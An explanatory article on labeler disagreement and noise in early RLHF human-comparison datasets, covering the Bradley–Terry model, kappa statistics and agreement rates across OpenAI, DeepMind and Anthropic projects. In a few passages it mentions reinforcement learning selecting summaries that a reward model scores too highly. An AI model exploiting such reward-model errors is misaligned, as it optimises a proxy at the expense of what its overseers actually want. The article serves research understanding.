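# Labeler disagreement and noise in early human-feedback datasets

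## Human comparisons and the question their disagreement raises

Labeler disagreement is the extent to which people who judge the same language model outputs make different choices. Developers use these judgments in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which relies on people's choices between outputs instead of a hand-written measure of quality. In the first large RLHF projects, between 2020 and 2022, labelers (contractors or crowdworkers paid to make the judgments) typically agreed about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The remaining 27% could mean that one output in each pair was better and labelers sometimes failed to notice, or that many pairs had no right answer because nothing in the task settled which output was better.

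### From comparisons to a reward model

The basic procedure comes from work on simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which clip showed the better behavior. The contractors took three to five seconds per pair on average. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the agent's reward. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI.

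For a language model, the procedure has three steps, which *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) laid out for summaries of Reddit posts. First, the developers collect several outputs for the same input, and a labeler says which of two is better. This judgment is called a comparison. Second, the developers train a reward model, which is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that produces a score instead of a prediction of the next word. Training adjusts the reward model until the outputs that labelers preferred tend to get the higher scores. Third, the language model writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce outputs that score higher. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the scores mean little for text unlike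 anything in the comparisons. The developers can then collect comparisons of the new outputs and repeat the steps.

People see very little of what happens in the last step. In the 2017 experiments, they gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and the reward model supplied the feedback on the rest.

A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the scores to the choices. If outputs A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

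$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

which rearranges to

$$\ln\frac{P(A \succ B)}{1-P(A \succ B)} = r_A - r_B$$

The difference between the two scores is the log-odds of the preference. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1, so the odds in favor of A are $e^1$, or about 2.7 to 1, and the model predicts that 73% of choices go to A. This figure matches the typical agreement rate only by coincidence, since the two percentages measure different things. A difference of 3 would give 95%, and equal scores give 50%. Only the difference matters, as with the Elo ratings of chess players, an analogy Christiano and colleagues use.

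Training picks the scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible. If a hundred people judged the same pair and 73 chose A, the best fit would be a score difference of about 1. An even split gives a difference of zero whether the labelers were careless, the outputs were equally good, or half the labelers wanted something the other half disliked.

This formula implies an explanation of why people disagree. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive it from a model in which every option has a fixed underlying value, each person perceives that value with some random error, and each person picks the option that looks best to them. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) similarly describes observed preferences as a "noisy reflection" of underlying strengths. Taken literally, this means that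 everyone shares one scale of quality and that people disagree mainly when two outputs are close together on it. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people make some mistakes even on easy pairs. This caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%. Kaufmann and colleagues also describe a refinement that gives each labeler a coefficient for precision, so that labelers can differ in how reliably they perceive quality, though the model still assumes they agree on what counts as quality.

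One can also use the formula without the theory, to record what share of people would choose A. The arithmetic is the same, but the score then describes the mix of people who happened to judge the output rather than the output itself.

### Measuring agreement

The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two people choose the same output. Stiennon and colleagues excluded comparisons on which either person was indifferent from their figure. Two people who guess will agree half of the time, so a raw percentage makes agreement look stronger than it is.

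Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When there are two options and each person picks the one shown first about half the time, $p_e$ is 0.5, and an agreement rate of 73% gives (0.73 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.46, a little under half of the way from chance to perfect agreement. If both people instead picked the output shown first 70% of the time, chance agreement would be 58%, and the same 73% would give a kappa of only 0.36.

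Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, advise against reporting percent agreement and recommend kappa or a related statistic. For balanced two-way choices this makes no real difference, since kappa is then twice the agreement rate minus one. Kappa is more useful for comparing tasks with different numbers of options. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four outputs, and the researchers themselves agreed about 60% of the time. Guessing gives only 25% agreement with four options, so the kappa is 0.47, practically the same as the 0.46 for 73% agreement on two-way choices.

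A value of 0.46 is poor by the conventions of computational linguistics. Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, report that people in the field widely took 0.8 to guarantee usable data and treated anything under 0.67 as suspect. They argue that the threshold is the wrong test for data meant for machine learning. A learning system can tolerate low reliability as long as the disagreement looks like random noise. If the disagreement has a pattern, the system learns that pattern along with the real ones, and its measured performance looks better than it should.

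The agreement rate alone is almost no help in determining why labelers disagree. Suppose every comparison has a right answer and each labeler independently finds it 84% of the time. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.84² + 0.16², or 73%, of the time. Now suppose labelers never make mistakes, but only 46% of the comparisons have a better output and the rest are toss-ups. Agreement is 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5, which is also 73%. The rate is the same again if 84% of labelers hold one standard, 16% hold the opposite one, and everyone applies their own without error. These cases are simplified, and real data presumably mix them, but they call for quite different remedies.

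### Four sources of disagreement

Random error is a slip that is independent from person to person, such as a misread sentence or a lapse of attention at the end of a shift. It is the only source of disagreement that collecting more labels can fix. If each labeler is right 84% of the time, the majority label of three people is right about 93% of the time, and with enough people it is almost always right. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) explain when it is a fair approximation to treat disagreement as random error. Labelers must share an understanding of what they are judging, hold views that are stable over time and across contexts, and work in an interface that does not distort their answers. They criticize current practice but accept that many RLHF tasks plausibly meet these conditions, especially when one response is clearly better.

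An ambiguous comparison is one on which people split because the task does not settle which output is better. For example, one summary may leave out an important point while the other contains a small inaccuracy, and the instructions don't specify which fault is worse. More labels will measure the split more exactly, but they won't converge on a right answer, because the task doesn't define one. Ziegler and colleagues ran into this in their own labeling and doubted that averaging would remove all the difficulties. They suggested changing the task instead, for example by asking people to describe what is wrong with a summary or to correct it. Two people who disagree about the worst problem may still accept that the other has found a problem. Ambiguity therefore depends partly on the question people are asked. Xu and Jurgens (2026) make the same point in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of annotator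 disagreement, where they observe that a text can be clear under one formulation of a task and ambiguous under another.

A stable difference between labelers returns when the same people judge again, because they apply different standards. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one labeler takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another actionable. Collecting more labels from such a group produces a steady but misleading majority, because the result depends on how many labelers of each kind the project hired. If the standards differ because people read the instructions differently, the researchers should rewrite the instructions. If people understood the instructions but want different things, someone has to decide whose standard counts or train the model to serve more than one.

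Shared error, a mistake that most labelers make in the same direction, raises agreement. Collecting more labels makes the wrong answer look more certain, and comparing labelers with one another won't expose it. Kraus and Kroll retell a cautionary case from media research, in which a UCLA team sorted television shows by how violent they were and worked hard to get its coders to agree. The coders did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Detecting this kind of error requires a judgment from outside the group, which is a reason to compare labelers with researchers as well as with each other, although that also fails if the researchers make the same mistake.

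Asking the same person the same question twice helps to separate some of these causes of disagreement. *Consistency is Key* (2023) classifies data by both agreement between people and each person's agreement with their own earlier answers. Where people differ from one another but repeat their own answers, the likely cause is a difference of perspective. Where they differ from one another and also change their own answers, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult. However, careless labelers and close comparisons both produce inconsistent answers, and telling them apart requires checking whether the inconsistency is concentrated in particular labelers or particular comparisons. The scheme also can't distinguish good data from an error that everyone makes every time.

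### Why the answer mattered for alignment

Some of the interest in human comparisons came from research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. Christiano and colleagues started from the difficulty of writing down a reward. Nobody knows how to express "clean the table" or "scramble an egg" as a function of a robot's sensors, and a simple approximation will often lead to behavior that earns a high reward without satisfying anyone. Comparisons offered a way around this because a person who cannot define good behavior may still recognize it. Stiennon and colleagues were also motivated in part by long-term concerns about misaligned systems. A false statement in a summary is easy to spot and does little harm, but they expected more capable systems to make subtler and more dangerous mistakes.

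The plan works only if there is something definite for people to recognize. If the labels were merely noisy, buying more comparisons, or several labels for each, would bring the reward model closer to the intended target. If the target was undefined, no number of labels would be enough. The reward model would still score every text, and training would still push the language model to raise that score, but on the contested comparisons the score would reflect the instructions, the interface and the choice of labelers. Comparisons were meant to avoid this kind of misspecified reward, which is harder to notice when it comes from people. Part of the difficulty, as Kaufmann and colleagues note, is that RLHF does not specify whose preferences a system should follow.

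Some comparisons fall between having a noisy answer and having no answer. Ghafouri and colleagues consider a labeler who would choose A over B in 75% of contexts. This can reflect a real but weak preference, which they think is defensible to train on. The same 75% could also come from the order in which the two outputs appeared, which a model should not learn. Researchers do not always make this distinction. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) now lists label noise and preference ambiguity as separate problems, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) write in *Diverging Preferences* that reward modeling typically assumes disagreement is simple noise, an assumption their data contradict.

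Researchers on the early projects had practical concerns about labeler disagreement before they had theoretical ones. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues reported that their labelers largely rewarded summaries that copied whole sentences from the source, which did not match the quality the researchers wanted. In response, Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers closely and monitored agreement between labelers and researchers throughout their 2020 project.

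## Agreement in OpenAI's 2020 summarization project

Agreement rates from the 2019 project show the mismatch between its labelers and researchers. For 5% of the questions, the project collected answers from five different labelers, and two of the researchers later answered a sample of these questions. For summaries of Reddit posts, Ziegler and colleagues found that two labelers picked the same summary out of four 46% ± 2% of the time, and two researchers did so 61% ± 5% of the time. A labeler and a researcher agreed only 38% ± 5% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The labelers may therefore have shared a standard that the researchers didn't. The eight-point gap between labeler-labeler and labeler-researcher agreement is not much larger than its uncertainty, but it is consistent with the labelers' preference for copied sentences.

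The speed of the 2019 process made the mismatch hard to catch. Labels went into training almost as soon as people gave them, so by the time anyone identified a poor labeler, the reward model might already have learned from their answers. For the 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues switched to large batches of comparisons and retrained their models between batches. They also communicated directly with the labelers.

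### Training labelers to match the researchers

The researchers defined the task as producing summaries of fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) that were as good as possible in their own judgment. They hired labelers because they couldn't compare enough summaries themselves. A labeler's accuracy therefore meant agreement with a researcher.

OpenAI's researchers first compared many summaries themselves, then hired a few labelers to do the same and discussed the disagreements before drafting instructions for a larger group. The instructions listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the same purpose as the post, brevity, and matching its style. They gave no fixed rule for trading one quality against another. The researchers told labelers they would learn this through practice and feedback, so labelers learned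 part of the standard only from examples of the researchers' choices.

About 80 contractors worked on the project, according to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. They came from the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling services, and they were paid by the hour rather than by the summary, which removed one reason to rush. Each contractor started with paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the contractors who met minimum standards for speed and for agreement with the researchers' own choices.

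In the main phase, a labeler first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what each one seemed to mean. The researchers found that this exposed ambiguities a reader might miss after seeing the post. The labeler then compared the two summaries on a nine-point scale, which recorded both the choice and the labeler's confidence in it. Most comparisons went to only one labeler, although the researchers knew that a majority of three labelers matched the researchers' choices more often than a single labeler did. But 10–20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, which the researchers used to track agreement. They also showed labelers cases of disagreement to help them improve.

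The researchers also continued to make some comparisons themselves so they could measure each labeler against their own answers. For each labeler, they calculated a confidence level above which that person's choices should match theirs 80% of the time on average. They used only labels above that level to choose between candidate reward models, though similar filtering of the training data did not help. Labelers could raise hard cases in a shared chat room, during office hours and sometimes in individual video calls. Good labelers stayed for the whole project, and the researchers dismissed the weakest.

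Labelers' criteria can gradually shift over a long project as new people join and experienced ones develop habits. Stiennon and colleagues call this labeler drift. Ziegler and colleagues had seen a version of it when labelers who rated samples from 1 to 10 adjusted their scores as the quality of the samples changed. Comparisons avoid that shift in scores because a labeler judges each output against another rather than against a remembered standard.

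To check for other kinds of drift, the 2020 team included the same type of comparison in most batches, pairing a summary by the post's author with one from the supervised baseline, a model trained only to imitate human-written summaries. The share of labelers' choices for each side stayed roughly constant, within noise. A large collective shift would probably have changed that share, but opposite shifts by different labelers could have cancelled out. The check also couldn't detect a bias that labelers had from the first day, or a change in how they judged the very different outputs of later models.

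### The agreement rates

The researchers calculated agreement using only which summary people preferred, ignoring how confident they were. The error margins below are one standard error, so the true rate should fall within the stated range about two times in three. Model sizes are given in parameters, the adjustable values in a neural network, and "B" stands for billion.

| Comparisons | Labeler and researcher | Two researchers | Two labelers |
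|---|---|---|---|
| Two summaries from the 1.3B supervised model | 77% ± 2% | 73% ± 4% | 68.6% ± 1.7% |
| Two summaries from the 6.7B supervised model | – | – | 70.8% ± 2.6% |
| Two summaries from the 6.7B model trained with feedback | – | – | 60.4% ± 5.9% |
| Two news summaries from a 6.7B supervised model | – | – | 66.9% ± 4.3% |
| Whole training corpus | 73% ± 3% (estimate) | – | 72% |
| Main evaluations against human-written summaries | 73% ± 3% | – | 73% ± 2% |

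The project's main figures, the 77% and 73% in the first row, cover only pairs from the 1.3B supervised model, because the researchers had labeled more of those than of any other kind. For the whole training corpus, Stiennon and colleagues averaged the individual labelers' rates, weighted by how much work each person did, and got 73%, so the 77% does not describe the typical training label well.

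Chance-corrected agreement between labelers and researchers on Reddit summaries rose from a kappa of about 0.17 in 2019 to 0.54 in 2020, while agreement among the researchers barely changed. This suggests that the labelers had moved toward the researchers, and that the task had not become any clearer to the researchers, who had defined it. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the hands-on process as an attempt to produce this effect. But the models, the instructions and the labelers all changed between the two projects, and nobody ran the 2020 project without the close supervision, so how much the supervision contributed to the improvement is unknown.

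Reviewers for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, disagreed about how much the labeling process mattered in *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020). In the published reviews, one dismissed close contact with labelers as a contribution, while another praised the care taken in training and prompting them. OpenAI kept the approach for *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), where a second labeler often gave detailed feedback on a task and the first could respond.

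The 2020 rates leave out cases where labelers were indifferent, and later work shows how much that can matter. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people judged 120 pairs of answers and could call a tie. The researchers excluded one person who agreed less with the rest. Among the other five, 63% of disagreements were between a tie and a definite choice, and kappa averaged 0.68 when two people both picked a side. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had experts rank long research reports. Agreement was 55.0% when a tie against a definite choice counted as a disagreement, and 82.9% when ties were treated more leniently. A rate that counts ties as disagreements can't sensibly be compared with OpenAI's 73%.

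Excluding judgments of indifference raises the 2020 agreement rates, because it removes some of the closest pairs. It also makes the remaining disagreement harder to dismiss, because in each case the two people preferred different summaries. Some of those preferences may have been slight, and the calculation gives a hesitant choice the same weight as a confident one.

### Why disagreement among researchers seemed reassuring

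Stiennon and colleagues cited the agreement rates as one check that human preferences reflected a real difference in quality. They reported that labelers agreed with researchers nearly as often as researchers agreed with each other. On the headline comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The standard error of that difference is about 4.6 points, so the two rates are indistinguishable. The NeurIPS reviewer who praised the training of labelers also found the comparison useful for calibrating label quality.

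The researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, even though they had defined the task and presumably understood it best. It would be unreasonable to expect more agreement from contractors, and this suggests that the remaining disagreement came from the comparisons rather than poor work. Stiennon and colleagues similarly attributed substantial noise to comparisons that were "quite difficult and subjective."

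Researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time when they worked separately and about 95% of the time in cases they had discussed, so this reasoning is wrong to treat 73% as a ceiling. Labelers who matched the 73% rate were about as consistent as a researcher working alone. That is a useful benchmark for hiring, but it doesn't show that either group was close to a right answer.

The argument also depends on the labelers' agreement with the researchers being independent evidence of quality, and it was hardly independent. The researchers had used their own answers to train labelers, kept those who agreed with them and dismissed the weakest. A high agreement rate shows that this training and selection worked, but they would have worked equally well for an eccentric standard if the researchers applied it consistently enough for others to learn.

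The labelers' agreement with each other raises a further difficulty. An appendix gives the first two rates in the table more precisely, as 77.7% and 73.4%, alongside 68.6% for two labelers. Suppose every comparison had a right answer and people made independent errors. If labelers are right with probability $a$ and researchers with probability $b$, then

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.686$$

$$ab + (1-a)(1-b) = 0.777$$

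In the solution, labelers were right about 80% of the time and researchers about 95%. Two researchers should then have agreed on about 91% of comparisons, far above the observed 73.4%. Allowing some comparisons to be harder than others can only raise the predicted figure, so it doesn't explain the gap. The gap is about twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance, though that would be unusual.

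The researchers may have differed from each other in stable ways, and labelers may have learned a compromise from their combined feedback. Such a labeler could agree with each researcher more often than the researchers agreed among themselves. But labelers who had all learned the same compromise should have agreed with each other more than 68.6% of the time. Another possibility is that the rates come from partly different comparisons and labelers. If the researchers happened to check easier pairs, or checked the better labelers more often, the calculation would not apply. If the samples were comparable, the data poorly fit the assumption that people made independent mistakes about one right answer.

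### Agreement on easy and hard comparisons

Agreement between labelers and researchers varied widely around the averages, from about 65% to about 85%. It was lowest when the least proficient labelers judged the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries from a single model trained by reinforcement learning. It was highest when the most proficient labelers judged the easiest comparisons, which were between a supervised model's summary and a human-written one. In both cases the researchers had sampled the model outputs at high temperature, a setting that makes the choice of words more random.

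This range reflects both the skill of the labelers and the difficulty of the pairs, so the researchers' agreement with each other is more informative. The same small team agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and about 80% of the easiest, corresponding to kappas of 0.30 and 0.60. On the hardest pairs, even the least proficient labelers agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other, so greater skill seems to have made little difference on those pairs.

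Plain carelessness can't explain why agreement fell as the summaries got closer in quality, because lapses of attention and misclicks should be about equally common on easy and hard pairs. Two other explanations both predict the drop. Labelers may make the subtler random errors that the Bradley–Terry formula assumes, or hard pairs may have no better summary.

### Comparisons between a trained model's own outputs

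Training a model with feedback may create more of these hard comparisons. To keep differences in quality between models from affecting the results, Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement on pairs of summaries written by the same model at the same temperature. Two labelers agreed on 70.8% of pairs from the 6.7B supervised model and 60.4% of pairs from the 6.7B model trained with feedback. Corrected for chance, agreement halved, from a kappa of about 0.42 to about 0.21.

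The second figure is uncertain. Its standard error of 5.9 points is what about 70 independent pairs of judgments would produce, and the drop of 10.4 points is about 1.6 times its own standard error. Other results also suggest a drop. The researchers' own agreement was lowest on pairs from a single model trained by reinforcement learning. The 6.7B reward model also matched labelers less often on the feedback-trained model's summaries (62.3% ± 2.1%) than on the supervised model's (69.7% ± 1.1%). This last result is more precise but has another possible explanation, since reinforcement learning had selected for summaries that the reward model scored highly, including any that it scored too highly.

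Agreement may have declined partly because the outputs had become more alike. After reinforcement learning, two summaries of the same post are likely to include the same points and be similar in length. In the extreme case, they differ by a few words and a labeler has nothing of substance to compare.

Stiennon and colleagues did not report how similar the paired summaries were. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues drew several outputs for each input and measured how much they differed in wording, topic and logical content. They reported lower diversity after RLHF than after supervised training, including among outputs for the same input. According to the review of earlier research in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026), training on preferences consistently reduces diversity.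 Similarity between the summaries is therefore a plausible cause of the lower agreement in 2020, though nobody has shown that it caused the drop.

Outputs can also become harder to compare because they improve. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), pairs of Korean annotators scored responses from 1 to 5 after half an hour of training. They gave identical scores 52.2% of the time, and agreement was highest for the worst responses and fell steadily toward the best. Bad answers often have an obvious fault. As model training removes those faults, labelers have to choose on finer points, which they may prioritize differently. The study used scores rather than comparisons, so it supports this explanation only indirectly.

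Hwang and colleagues had experts rank reports from several AI research systems. The experts agreed less when the systems were close in quality. Agreement rose substantially when the analysis included only one strong, one middling and one weak system. The same people can therefore appear more or less reliable depending on which systems produced the outputs.

Two summaries can be close in quality because they are almost identical or because they have different but similarly serious faults. An agreement rate of 60% could come from either kind of pair. Disagreement between labelers matters little when the summaries are almost identical, since either choice would teach the reward model much the same thing. It matters more when the faults differ, because the choice teaches the reward model which fault to penalize.

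The mix of comparisons changed during the 2020 project. According to the list of sources that Stiennon and colleagues published, none of the roughly 47,000 comparisons used for their third generation of reward models compared two summaries from the same reinforcement-learning model. About half of the roughly 17,600 comparisons they added for the final generation did. The 72% agreement between labelers is an average over the whole corpus, and agreement was probably lower in the newest data, which the researchers needed to improve their latest models.

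## Agreement in the question-answering, instruction and dialogue projects of 2021 and 2022

After the 2020 project, developers used comparisons for tasks where labelers had less to check answers against. A labeler can check a summary against a short post, but a story, a piece of advice or a chat reply often has no source. Despite this, most of the published agreement rates fell between 73% and 80%. The exception was a dataset from the AI developer Anthropic, where researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time.

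### Answers with references

WebGPT is a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that searches the web and writes a paragraph-length answer with quoted references. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) collected about 21,500 comparisons of such answers. Nearly all the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Ten contractors from Upwork supplied about a quarter of the project's human data, and 46 from the labeling company Surge AI supplied the rest. The five busiest contractors produced around half of the data, so the reward model learned largely from a few people.

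Each comparison took about ten minutes, compared with a few seconds for the video clips of 2017. To make comparisons as unambiguous as possible, Nakano and colleagues broke the judgment into steps. A labeler read the question and the first answer, rated how trustworthy its references were, and marked how well each claim was supported and whether it was relevant. After doing the same for the second answer, the labeler compared the two on several qualities, such as coherence and the amount of unsupported information, and then made an overall choice. The instructions roughly ranked the criteria, with unsupported information first and irrelevant information usually last.

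The researchers asked labelers to judge whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported an answer, not whether the answer was true. Support is easier to agree on, but a well-supported answer can still be false. For most of the project, labelers had to complete every step on only 10% of comparisons and could go straight to the overall choice on the rest.

To measure agreement, Nakano and colleagues completed about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to every labeler. Researchers and labelers agreed 74% of the time, and labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time. With so few questions, the one-point difference is not meaningful. The researchers argue that references make feedback less noisy and improve agreement between labelers. That is plausible, but confirming it would require a matching agreement rate for answers without references. Both rates are about the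 same as those for summaries a year earlier, although question answering is the harder task to judge.

DeepMind used a similar design for its question-answering model GopherCite, which supports each answer with a word-for-word quotation. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, asked raters whether each of two answers was plausible and whether its quotation supported it, and then which answer they preferred. The researchers first compared candidate raters' choices with their own on a quality-assurance set and kept those who agreed with them at least 85% of the time. These raters supplied all the training data.

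The 85% is an entry requirement, so it is not comparable to WebGPT's 74%, which is a measured rate. People who pass such a test have been partly lucky, so their later agreement will tend to be lower than their score. If the test had twenty questions, for example, someone who agrees with the researchers 75% of the time in the long run would have about a 23% chance of passing. The questions may also have been easier than usual. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other on only 73% of ordinary summary comparisons, so few of them could have reached 85% agreement with a colleague on those.

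### Instructions from customers

InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow written instructions, had a much broader task. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, took most of their prompts from customers trying out OpenAI's models. Almost half of these asked for new text, such as a story or an advertisement, and only 4% asked for a summary. The labelers had not written these prompts and did not know how the customers planned to use the results, so they had to infer what each customer wanted.

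OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and the labeling company Scale AI. Candidates ranked several outputs and flagged sensitive text, and the researchers compared both sets of answers with their own, using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. The researchers also graded the responses candidates wrote to sensitive prompts and asked candidates which subjects and cultural groups they felt able to judge.

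These labelers agreed with each other 72.6% ± 1.5% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues called this rate "quite high" for such a complex task and noted that researchers had agreed on 73% of summary comparisons. Later in the paper, they cited the figure of about 73% as evidence that their labelers disagreed on many examples, and both descriptions are fair. The screening was not clearly responsible for the rate, since a separate group who never took the test agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

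Unclear prompts can account for only a small part of the disagreement. Labelers marked about 8% of the prompts in the reward model's data as ambiguous. Even if people had split evenly on every comparison from those prompts, that would explain only four of the 27 percentage points of disagreement. The rest arose on prompts that labelers thought they understood. Even a clear prompt can lead to an ambiguous comparison, because two people may both understand a request for a story but like different stories.

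Unlike labelers on earlier projects, each labeler ranked between four and nine outputs at once. The researchers converted every ranking into pairs, up to 36 from a single prompt, so a labeler who misread the prompt could get many pairs wrong. Ouyang and colleagues found that pairs from the same ranking were so closely correlated that shuffling them into one dataset as separate examples made the reward model overfit.

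### Conversations with crowdworkers

Anthropic supervised its labelers much less closely. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers held conversations with a language model and chose between two replies at each turn. In one version of the task, they asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behavior and chose the more harmful reply. The researchers mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

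Most of the data came from US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. About 20 of them had produced roughly 80% of the data when the researchers reviewed their work. The researchers kept people whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, assuming that good writers would also be good judges, and did not filter anyone by agreement. They hoped a large, diverse dataset would be as useful as a smaller one that was checked more closely.

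Bai and colleagues later judged about 320 of the comparisons themselves and agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, a rate they described as poor. Correcting for chance gives a kappa of about 0.26, less than half the 0.54 for labelers and researchers in the 2020 summarization project. A sample of 320 has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole gap. They suspected the sample was unusually difficult, because their reward model predicted the crowdworkers' choices several percentage points less accurately on it than on the full test set.

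Lack of training may partly explain the low agreement rate. The crowdworkers had no examples of the researchers' choices to learn from, did little fact-checking, and often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. The setup also differed from InstructGPT's because the crowdworkers had written their own side of the conversation and knew what they wanted from it, while the researchers were judging replies to somebody else. Some of the disagreement may have come from researchers guessing wrong about what the crowdworker wanted, in which case the crowdworker's label was the better one.

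Some evidence suggests that part of the disagreement was specific to individual crowdworkers. The largest reward model, which Anthropic trained to predict crowdworkers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. A model that learned the crowdworkers' standard would have had no such advantage if they had all applied the same one without error. The reward model may have learned what the crowdworkers had in common and lost some of their individual slips and habits. However, the advantage was small and came from the same 320 comparisons.

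### Books and single responses

OpenAI's book project had the highest agreement rate. The model in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* summarizes short passages, then combines and summarizes the results until it has a summary of the whole book. For the final evaluation, the researchers chose 40 popular books from 2020 and assigned two labelers to each. Each labeler read the book, wrote a summary and rated the models' summaries on a seven-point scale. The two labelers agreed on the relative quality of the models' summaries nearly 80% of the time.

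These labelers had the advantage of knowing the book thoroughly, and many people in the pool had already worked on the 2020 project. They had instructions to judge each summary relative to its length, so they didn't have to decide whether a fuller summary was better than a brief one. The summaries also came from models of 6 billion and 175 billion parameters with different kinds of training, which probably made some differences obvious. The rate applies only to this evaluation. For most of the training comparisons, labelers had not read the book and judged summaries of a single passage or of a set of earlier summaries.

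Labeler agreement is harder to establish from published evidence for Sparrow, the DeepMind dialogue agent described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) puts it in a similar range to agreement in the OpenAI and Anthropic projects, but gives no figure.

Google's dialogue model LaMDA doesn't fit the comparison, because its raters judged one response at a time. According to *LaMDA* (2022), they decided whether a response made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. The instructions told them to answer no to the first question if they were in doubt. A default like this can raise agreement without making raters more certain, because those who share a doubt will give the same label.

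Agreement on single responses also has a different baseline. In LaMDA's safety data, 41,810 of 48,348 responses, or about 86.5%, were labeled "safe". Two people who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree about 77% of the time (0.865² + 0.135²), which is higher than WebGPT's 74% agreement.

### Why the rates are hard to compare

The table covers the projects with a measured rate for choices between outputs.

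| Project | Who was compared | Agreement rate | Treatment of ties | How the project chose labelers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues | Researcher and labeler | 74% | A neutral label against a definite choice counts as half an agreement | Paid trial and manual checks |
| WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues | Two labelers | 73% | As above | As above |
| InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues | Two training labelers | 72.6% ± 1.5% | Labelers could tie outputs; no counting rule given with the rate | Screening test with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with researchers |
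| Anthropic's dialogue data, Bai and colleagues | Researcher and crowdworker | About 63% | No ties; the dataset leaves out the weakest preferences | Quality of written conversations |
| Book summaries, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* | Two labelers who had read the same book | Nearly 80% | No counting rule given with the rate | Training similar to the 2020 project, with many of the same people |

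Anthropic's 63% is most comparable to WebGPT's 74%, since both measure agreement between researchers and the people they hired. InstructGPT's 72.6% instead measures agreement among labelers, who can agree with each other while sharing a standard that the researchers reject, as seems to have happened in OpenAI's 2019 project. Anthropic's crowdworkers may have agreed with one another more than 63% of the time.

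Labeler selection also affects agreement. OpenAI screened InstructGPT's labelers partly for agreement with its researchers, and people who agree with the same researchers tend to agree with each other. Anthropic did not screen for this, so the ten-point gap between the two projects could exist even if their comparisons were equally clear. The outputs also differed, and labelers agree more easily when comparing a strong model with a weak one than when comparing two attempts by the same model.

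Leaving out weak preferences should make agreement look better, which makes Anthropic's low rate more striking. In a small experiment in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of personalized responses and judged them again three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers then used only the strong preferences to test their models. Counting only those would raise the rate by about six points without making anyone more consistent, although in a sample this small the gap between strong and weak preferences could be partly chance.

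### The effect of counting ties

The way a study counts ties can change its agreement rate by more than most of the differences in the table. WebGPT's labelers chose among five options ranging from "A much better" to "B much better", with "equally good" in the middle. If one labeler called the answers equally good and another preferred A, Nakano and colleagues counted that as half an agreement.

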